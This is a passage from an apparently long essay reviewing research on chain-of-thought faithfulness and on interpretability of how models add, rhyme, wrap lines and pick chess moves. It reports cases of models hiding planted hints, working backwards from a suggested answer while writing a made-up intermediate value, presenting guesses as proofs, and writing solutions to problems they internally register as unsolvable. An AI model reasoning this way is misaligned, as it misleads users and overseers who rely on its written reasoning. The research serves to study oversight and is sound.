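It also does not show that models have context-sensitive skill. A model that answers "radon" has written no steps, but the steps it needed are easy to state, and it may have taken them silently, like Ryle's boy doing a sum in his head. The questions also follow fixed patterns, so the model has little chance to adjust to circumstances that no rule covers.

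Tasks where writing steps makes models perform worse are better candidates for skill, but they have simpler explanations too. In the vehicle task, direct answers were better because memorising licence plates helped, and that is closer to rote learning than to skill. In the grammar task, Liu and colleagues made each invalid string by changing one letter of a valid one, so a model could often detect it by noticing a pair of letters that never occurred in the examples, which is an easy rule to write down. The face task is harder to explain so simply, because the descriptions people would naturally give did not distinguish the faces.

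Models may also need fewer written steps with practice. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) describes models that wrote more reasoning early in reinforcement learning and less later on. After training, they maintained their performance even without the reasoning tokens. When He and colleagues removed the reasoning chains of trained models, performance fell sharply, perhaps because the problems were harder.

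A model that no longer needs to write its steps may be like Dreyfus's driver, who stops deliberating with practice, or it may still be working through them internally. Measuring its accuracy is not enough to tell which.

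## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers can test whether the answer depends on the written steps by changing or removing them. If the answer stays the same, the model's competence at that problem does not come from those steps. A changed answer shows that the steps contributed to it, though perhaps not in the way they describe.

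### Four conditions for a faithful chain

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to count as a faithful explanation. One of its examples is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. A model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds the three sides to get 30.

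Causal relevance means that each step affects the answer. If the model could write the opposite of a step and still answer 30, that step is irrelevant. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the source, the geometry it wrote is not the reason for its answer.

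Completeness means that the chain includes every factor critical to the answer, though it need not list every internal operation. Soundness means that the steps follow the rules of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A reader can check only soundness from the text alone, because the other conditions concern causes and testing them takes an experiment.

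### Planted hints

In one such experiment, researchers plant something in the prompt to sway the model, then check whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern favoured a wrong answer, the models produced detailed justifications for it.

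Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time. The paper suggests that its hints were more explicit than those in the earlier test, that it counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since then. Another study that Barez and colleagues cite found a rate of 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning. Across all these tests, R1 left out the hint in roughly a quarter to three fifths of cases.

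A chain of thought that omits a hint does not show what the model did with the hint. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a case described by Barez and colleagues. The prompt gave a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a derivation of several steps in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to the answer 4.

The attribution graph showed that Claude worked backwards from the suggested answer of 4 instead of calculating the cosine first. It found that the cosine had to be 4/5 = 0.8 to give that answer, and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. A reader would find no error in the arithmetic after 0.8, and would have to calculate the cosine independently to discover that the value was made up. This is a single case from an older model, but it shows that a hint can determine the written steps as well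 as the answer.

### What hint tests miss

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count an incomplete account as a false one. Barez and colleagues consider an incomplete account unfaithful, so the disagreement is partly about what "unfaithful" means. But the objection matters here because a chain of thought could omit the hint and still contribute heavily to the answer.

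In one experiment, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When models switched to that option, at least 80% of their chains did not mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava then removed the hint from the prompt but kept the chain that the model had written under its influence. They calculated:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the chain written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the plain question and the chain written without it)

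This difference was above zero for all three small models in the main experiment, on all three sets of questions. It would have been zero if the models had taken their answer straight from the hint without using the chain. The chains therefore carried some of the hint's influence, even though they never mentioned it.

The experiment shows that the chain can affect the answer, but the model may still have written the chain by working backwards from the hint. A derivation written to reach 4 would probably also push a model towards 4 when the prompt contained no hint.

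Zaman and Srivastava also sampled up to 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one chain in a batch would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, this was almost 90% in batches of 16. They conclude that a single chain often omits the hint because it is a compressed account. But this probability rises quickly with batch size even when a model rarely mentions the hint. If 10 chains out of 100 mentioned it, a random batch of 16 would include at least one of them about 84% of the time, although a single random chain would omit it 90% of the time.

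The effect of sampling more chains also depended on the kind of hint. It made little difference for the small models when the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares beside the right options. Their chains almost never referred to these hints, so compression is a less plausible explanation in these cases.

### Cut and edited chains

Researchers can also change the chain itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers cut them off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer.

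The full chain of written steps changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. The model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions without steps, whereas on AQuA the steps raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. This suggests that models rely on the steps when a problem is too hard to answer directly. On a set of logic questions, however, the model relied on the steps more than it did on any other set except AQuA, even though they raised its accuracy by only one point.

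Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written steps. In one problem, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its written steps. The question still gave 24%, but the model used the altered figure and got 6%. That was not one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

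Editing a reasoning model's chain of thought can also change its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting thoughts into the chain, such as one about avoiding Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1 normally gave the expected answer more than 99% of the time, but this fell to 44% when the inserted thought was plausible and 26% when it was extreme. The chain clearly had a strong influence on the answer, yet R1 told the user about the plausible thought in only 35% of cases and the extreme one in 5%.

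Either result of an editing test can be interpreted in more than one way. If the answer stays the same after a step is removed, the model may still have used that step originally, because models often have several ways to reach an answer and can fall back on another. If the answer changes, the edit may have disrupted the model simply by producing text unlike anything it would write. Barez and colleagues describe distinguishing between these interpretations as an open problem.

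### Mistakes that do not reach the answer

If a model wrote a wrong step but still reached the right answer, that would be evidence of unwritten computation, even if nobody had edited the chain. For example, a model might calculate the triangle's third side as 16 and then add 13 instead, without comment. Barez and colleagues cite *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) as documenting silent corrections like this.

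The 2026 version of that paper, however, presents them as a negative result. Arcuschin and colleagues searched five models' answers to mathematics and physics problems and flagged silent corrections in 0% to about 2% of the correct ones. They think the model had probably seen these problems in training. In one of them, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 and went on to give the right answer. The later steps may have contributed a good deal to that answer, though the faulty equation plainly did not.

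The paper's main evidence comes from pairs of questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, explaining that the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, the stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but a model that followed the first would have answered yes to the second question.

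Across 4,834 such pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave systematically contradictory answers to 13.5%, DeepSeek-R1 to 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that models lean towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and then argue for that answer, and they found signs of this in the activations before the reasoning began. A change of wording might also make a model recall different facts, but this cannot explain the cases where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Those cases made up a median of 18% of the contradictory pairs in the models that had enough of them to analyse.

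On problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, models sometimes reached the right answer through a step that proved nothing. One problem is to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had shown there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. That is correct, but the written steps don't justify it. Claude may have guessed from experience of similar problems. If so, it used a useful skill but presented the guess as a proof.

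### Answers that are settled early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to find when in its chain of thought a model settles on its answer. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at successive points and predicted the final answer in three ways: by training probes to read it from the activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by having a separate model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had settled on.

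On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, and the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy along the chain, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate.

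| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's chains therefore seem to track its progress closely on the hard questions. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS. Difficulty also depends on the model. For a version of R1 with only 1.5 billion weights, the MMLU answers became readable mainly in the second half of the chain.

When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence before the written reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. By contrast, on a question about the programming language Python, the probe's confidence in one option had risen to 90% when R1's reasoning identified the version as Python 3, not Python 2. Both the text and the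 probe then switched to another answer.

"Performative" may be too strong for the first case. A person who is sure of an answer may still go through the alternatives in case one is better, and the Python example shows that such a check can succeed. But checking rarely mattered on MMLU, where stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Passages in which R1 reconsidered or backtracked were about half as common in chains where the probe had been confident throughout, so the doubt R1 expressed often reflected some real uncertainty.

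Activations can also contain information that the text contradicts. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave models mathematics problems made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information, and the models often wrote out a solution anyway. The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a problem was solvable and another to detect whether the model's text treated it as solvable. The two probes relied on partly different patterns in the activations. Invented solutions differed from honest refusals mainly in the pattern used by the second probe, and warning the models that a problem might be unsolvable also mostly changed that pattern.

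This suggests that some models detect that a problem has no solution but write one anyway. The evidence is indirect, because the first probe was trained on whether each problem was actually solvable. It shows that the model contains this information, but the model may make little use of it.

### Which steps matter

A long chain may contain hundreds of steps, of which only a few affect the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without editing them. From each point in a chain, they had the model write 50 new continuations and counted how many ended in the original answer. The importance of a step is then:

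P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before it)

They called a step consequential if it clearly changed this probability by more than ten percentage points. In one chain about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which did not change the probability. Much later it wrote that it might have put point A in the wrong place, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. The wording of the two doubts gives no sign that the second would have a much larger effect.

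For Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was lower still with reasoning on. Consequential steps were more common on hard problems. Nearly every response to the AIME competition problems contained at least one, while many responses to easy school problems contained none. Suggesting an answer in the prompt made them rarer. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, the share of responses with a consequential step was 58% ordinarily and 15% with the suggestion.

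Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best of them did better than chance, but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on chains that ended in a right answer. The experiment did not test how well people would do.

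A step can be necessary and still score zero on this measure, which identifies where the outcome was in doubt. In the cups problem, a model that tracks the ball reliably would write the same positions on every run, so writing them would not change the probability of the final answer. Yet when He and colleagues replaced the whole chain with filler in a similar task, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

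The same limitation affects another of Du and colleagues' findings. With reasoning turned on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, and they infer that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But they estimated those chances by letting the model write full chains of reasoning, so a high chance of success at the first step does not show that the model could have answered without writing.

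Activations seem to be a better guide than the text to whether a chain is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write. They trained a simple classifier on how these words changed from layer to layer and over the course of the chain. On chains from the model Qwen3, the classifier distinguished faithful chains from unfaithful ones with an average accuracy of about 75% across five datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model given only the text averaged about 58%. The classifier was trained on chains that other researchers had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so any mistakes in those labels carry over to it.

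### The chain as working state

A model may need its written steps to reach an answer, even if they don't explain how it got there. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person forgets everything that has happened since they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board, think, and add one word. They would write down what they needed to continue, such as an intermediate total, and leave out most of the thinking that produced it.

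On this view, the chain is the external state of a computation. It holds the information that passes from one forward pass to the next. Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between a state and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones by multiplying them in pairs and adding the results:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

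The program needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to produce 42, but you can't tell from the list how the program does this, because other methods would produce the same list. A program could also work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second, so the list might leave out some intermediate results.

The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well but mislead anyone who took it at face value. Levy and colleagues suggest that the model might likewise use a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something else.

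That is possible in principle, but there is some evidence against it. When Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the chains, accuracy stayed about the same, which would be unlikely if the exact phrasing carried a code. The altered Huhulian percentage also affected the later steps as its ordinary meaning would suggest. Levy and colleagues themselves acknowledge that training on so much human language may incline models to use words in their usual sense. But both of Lanham and colleagues' results come from a 2023 model that wrote a few sentences at a time, and reinforcement learning on much longer chains could have changed how newer models use words.

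Even when the written steps mean what they appear to mean, they do not show how the model got from one to the next. In the cups problem, a reader can check every position of the ball in the text, but cannot tell from it whether the model applied a general rule for swaps or recalled something similar from its training. Researchers have to look inside the forward pass to find out.

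## How models add, rhyme, wrap lines and choose chess moves internally

Researchers have looked inside the forward pass to see how networks do several tasks without writing any steps, including adding two numbers, rhyming a couplet, breaking a line of text in the right place and choosing a chess move. The studies of the first three tasks used language models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The chess networks are also transformers, but trained on chess positions, so they are evidence of what a forward pass can compute but not of what a model can learn from text.

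### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Most nodes in these graphs are features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers label by checking which inputs activate them. For this sum, the features form two parallel pathways.

The first pathway estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The second pathway works out the last digit. A feature that detects the 9 in 59 feeds into a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

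Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit settles the answer as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. The second pathway uses a memorised table of last digits, much like the addition table children learn. The table covers 100 pairs of digits, whereas memorising every sum of two numbers below 100 would take 10,000 entries.

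The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for this conversation showed the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned the two skills. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps led to correct predictions, whether or not they matched those explanations.

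Barez and colleagues classify this case as a latent shortcut and regard accounts of this type as "lossy, not false", which seems too generous here. Claude's remark about 6 and 9 is roughly right, but Claude also described a step that it apparently did not take. However, Claude gave this account after answering, so it is not a chain of thought that could have produced the answer. If Claude had first written out the digits and the carried 1, later tokens could have depended on them, and Claude might then have used the schoolbook method.

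### A bag of heuristics or a clock

Researchers disagree about whether the way models add counts as an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that it does not. They examined neurons, the units in the part of each layer that processes each position separately, in four downloadable models. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to do arithmetic correctly.

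Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as an even first number. No single neuron picked out 158, but the small effects of many neurons combined to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

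They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the switched-off heuristic should apply, and fell less on other problems. The model still got some of the affected problems right, partly because the remaining heuristics favoured the right answer. Problems the model originally got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right, but the heuristics' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

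Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a much tidier account. They found that models represent a number as a position on several dials at once. On a dial with ten positions, 36 sits at 6 and 59 sits at 9. Other dials have 2, 5 and 100 positions, and a straight line represents the number's overall size. On a dial with T positions, the number a has the coordinates

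cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

Adding b means turning the dial forward b positions. On the dial of ten, turning 9 positions from 6 leads past zero to 5. On the dial of a hundred, turning 59 positions from 36 leads to 95. The dials and the line together form a kind of helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock algorithm.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) copy the dials for both numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 produce the dials for the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. In a patching test, values calculated from the formula had about 86% as much effect on the answer as the model's own activations. Values from a formula without dials, using only powers of the number, had 37% as much effect.

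Two of the three models in this study, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, also appear in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, so differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement. The two groups may be describing some of the same neurons. A neuron that reads the dial of ten might be active for every sum that ends in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would count that as a heuristic. They accept that dial-like features contribute, but think other heuristics are also needed.

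Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how layers 14 to 18 combine two dials into one, so it is unclear whether the model uses a general method or memorised patterns. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, a single operation that would work for every pair of numbers. But a large set of memorised patterns could produce the same dials. Their account also fits Llama 3.1 8B least well, although that model was the best at addition. It got 98% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J, yet the dials for the sum had less influence on its answers. Llama may use several methods together.

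Both groups studied models that treat a number of up to three digits as one token. A model that reads numbers digit by digit would at least have to combine the digits first, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that it might add differently.

### The same table in a journal citation

Claude uses its narrow table of last digits in many contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for last digits 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had begun at minute 6. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the end time was likely to be minute 45.

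The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. The same mechanism thus contributes to sums that look nothing alike in the text, as a causal common factor in Davies's sense should.

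Claude can also use an intermediate result without writing it down. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make Claude more likely to write "9", but they also supply the 9 for the multiplication. Other features that indicate a further step help Claude write 27.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the addition table that Claude uses, but they do not know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it finds the numbers to add. Ryle's weak chess player lacked this ability to recognise when what he knows is relevant.

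### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected Claude to compose the line without a plan and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, as a model that writes one token at a time might.

The attribution graph showed instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The rabbit features then influenced the middle of the line as well as its end. They activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

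The researchers tested this by changing the plan. When they suppressed the rabbit features, Claude wrote towards "habit" instead and chose different words leading up to it. When they inserted a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, Claude wrote a line ending in "green". These changes affected the last word only when the researchers made them at the line-break token.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began with a line about the moon's gentle light, which Claude originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the feature for "green" was inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead. The new line does not rhyme, but it is grammatical, suits the scene and leads naturally to its last word.

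Inserting a word shows that a planned word can shape a whole line, and suppressing one shows that Claude was relying on it in this case. It is less clear how often Claude plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may have written the others without planning, or the method may have missed the features.

The rule "end on a word that rhymes" is easy to state, and the graph explains fairly well how Claude follows it. It is harder to state a rule for writing a sensible line that leads to that word. The comparison features explain the word "like", but not why it makes sense to compare a hungry person who grabs a carrot to a rabbit.

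### Running out of room on a line

Old emails, computer code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives each token as a number that doesn't show how many characters the token contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku still breaks lines in the right places.

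In the main example, lines can hold up to 50 characters, and the current line, which ends in "also called", has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so Claude should start a new line. In a matching example about tin, the next word fits.

Claude first estimates how many characters the line already contains. Attention heads in the first layers roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length in characters, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Each head covers a different stretch of the line. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

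The model represents the character count as a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own dimension would use too much of the model's capacity. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, for example 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location.

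Claude also stores the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads compare this width with the current line's character count by rotating one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full, whether the limit is 40 characters or 140. A single head would give similar signals for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish them.

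Finally, Claude compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. The word fits if

characters remaining − characters in the next word ≥ 0

Late in the model, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. It ranked a place where the line should break above one where it should not 91% of the time.

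Two experiments support this account. When the researchers replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with those for other counts, they changed whether Claude broke the line. They also created an illusion by adding "@@", which programmers' tools use to mark the start of a changed passage of code. Some counting heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and Claude became much less likely to start a new line, although the line was as long as before. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs common in code.

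The illusion suggests that a cue that helps Claude in code misleads it in ordinary prose. A counting program would not make that mistake, but it would have to be given the line width. Claude infers the width from the text, and in tests with limits from 15 to 150 characters it was usually breaking lines correctly by the third line. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how it combines the lengths of earlier lines into one limit. The tests also leave open whether Claude could report its count.

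Later work suggests that the neat curve is not the whole explanation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes fitting a helix to the character counts in a model before and after further training. The fit was fairly good for 20 to 150 characters (R² = 0.69, where 1 is perfect) but poor for 20 to 300 (0.18). Training the model to break lines raised the fit in the shorter range only to 0.73 and left an error of 4.6 characters. Training it to match an ideal helix raised the fit to 0.93 but left a larger error of 7.3 characters, so a closer fit did not mean better line breaking.

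### Strong chess without search

Chess was Dreyfus's favourite example of intuition, whereas chess programs traditionally searched through possible continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play without search.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer with 270 million weights trained on 10 million games from the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, scored every legal move in every position, and the transformer learned to predict these scores. To choose a move, the network runs once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted score, without generating a sequence of future moves.

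The table compares it with other players. Leela Chess Zero is a program that learned by playing against itself, and its policy network suggests moves before any search.

| Player | Search | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network | No | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |
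| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 1755 | 66.5% |

The transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues give several possible reasons for the gap between this rating and its rating against bots. People, unlike bots, tend to resign in lost positions, the two groups rarely play each other, and bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

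Memorisation cannot explain the result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But some of the play behind the rating used search. The network had trouble finishing games it was winning, because it rated many moves as certain wins and could switch aimlessly between plans. So when its five best moves all looked like near-certain wins and Stockfish agreed, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them.

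Dreyfus was right that a player can be strong without examining long sequences of moves at the board. But the network's ability came from search, because it learned from scores that Stockfish produced by searching.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only language model in the table, played much worse than the specialised networks, but its rating of 1755 is respectable for a model that learned chess from text and chose its moves without written reasoning. Language models that reason in words had not matched the specialised networks by April 2026, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that none was then known to have reached competition level.

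### Look-ahead inside the network

A chess network that runs without a separate search algorithm might still look ahead within a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so researchers can see which squares hold important information.

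In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who looked only at the first move would see White give away a knight. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook move should influence its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues found this in three ways:

- They patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the one that mattered most was where the piece would land on the third move (h4 in the example). In layer 10, changing it typically reduced a 50% probability of the right move to about 13%.
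- One attention head often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in that head to zero reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers.
- A probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

The researchers chose puzzles where they expected Leela to look ahead. They started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. Many of these involved a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not immediately capture the piece that had moved. Leela therefore looks ahead in some difficult positions, but it may evaluate most positions in other ways.

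Some chess positions are hard to judge by looking a few moves ahead. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and no short sequence of moves proves that the stronger side will never break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position where a chess transformer chose the only move that led to a fortress and correctly evaluated the game as a draw. This is one example, but it looks more like recognising a type of position than calculating.

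### When the right move loses out

The network can find the right move by look-ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, its early choices were simple captures, then checks, and only the complete network chose the correct knight sacrifice. In thousands of other puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not.

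The three tests of Jenner and colleagues showed that the look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. The solutions were lost because the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. About 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to weaken this preference, Leela found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. A separate part of the network, which predicts who will win, had rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of them.

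A preference for safety is sensible in most games, since an unsound sacrifice usually loses. Leela mistakenly applied it where a winning combination was available. We would expect an expert to notice that exception, and Leela's look-ahead had in a sense found it.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced a similar mistake in a newer version of Leela. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers linked the error to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of one of the pawns. They also found largely separate pathways for different candidate moves, which the network evaluates in parallel, whereas people usually describe calculating one line after another.

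### Whether narrow parts can make up a skill

A network can build a general skill out of crude parts, although the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests that crude tricks and real skill are alternatives. Each of Claude's counting heads makes a rough estimate of the current line's length based on average token length. Together, these estimates add up to a count accurate enough for other heads to compare with any line width. Changing this count alters Claude's line breaks predictably, which would not happen if Claude relied on unrelated tricks, because they would not need a shared count.

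The two readings of addition need descriptions of very different lengths. Nikankin and colleagues needed 3,200 neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's activations for a sum with a nine-term formula. If researchers find that the missing step is equally simple, addition will be a clear counterexample to Cheng's claim that rules cannot capture a model's valuable abilities. If the step consists of thousands of special cases, the formula will describe only the result.

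Short rules work less well for chess. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for some of the features they found and checked the rules against real positions. One feature marked squares where a check would force the loss of a rook or queen. The rule held for 71.5% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 11.6% of the squares where the rule held. The rule describes fairly well what the feature detects, but it omits whatever else determines when the feature becomes active. Other features, such as those that detect a particular piece, matched their rules perfectly.

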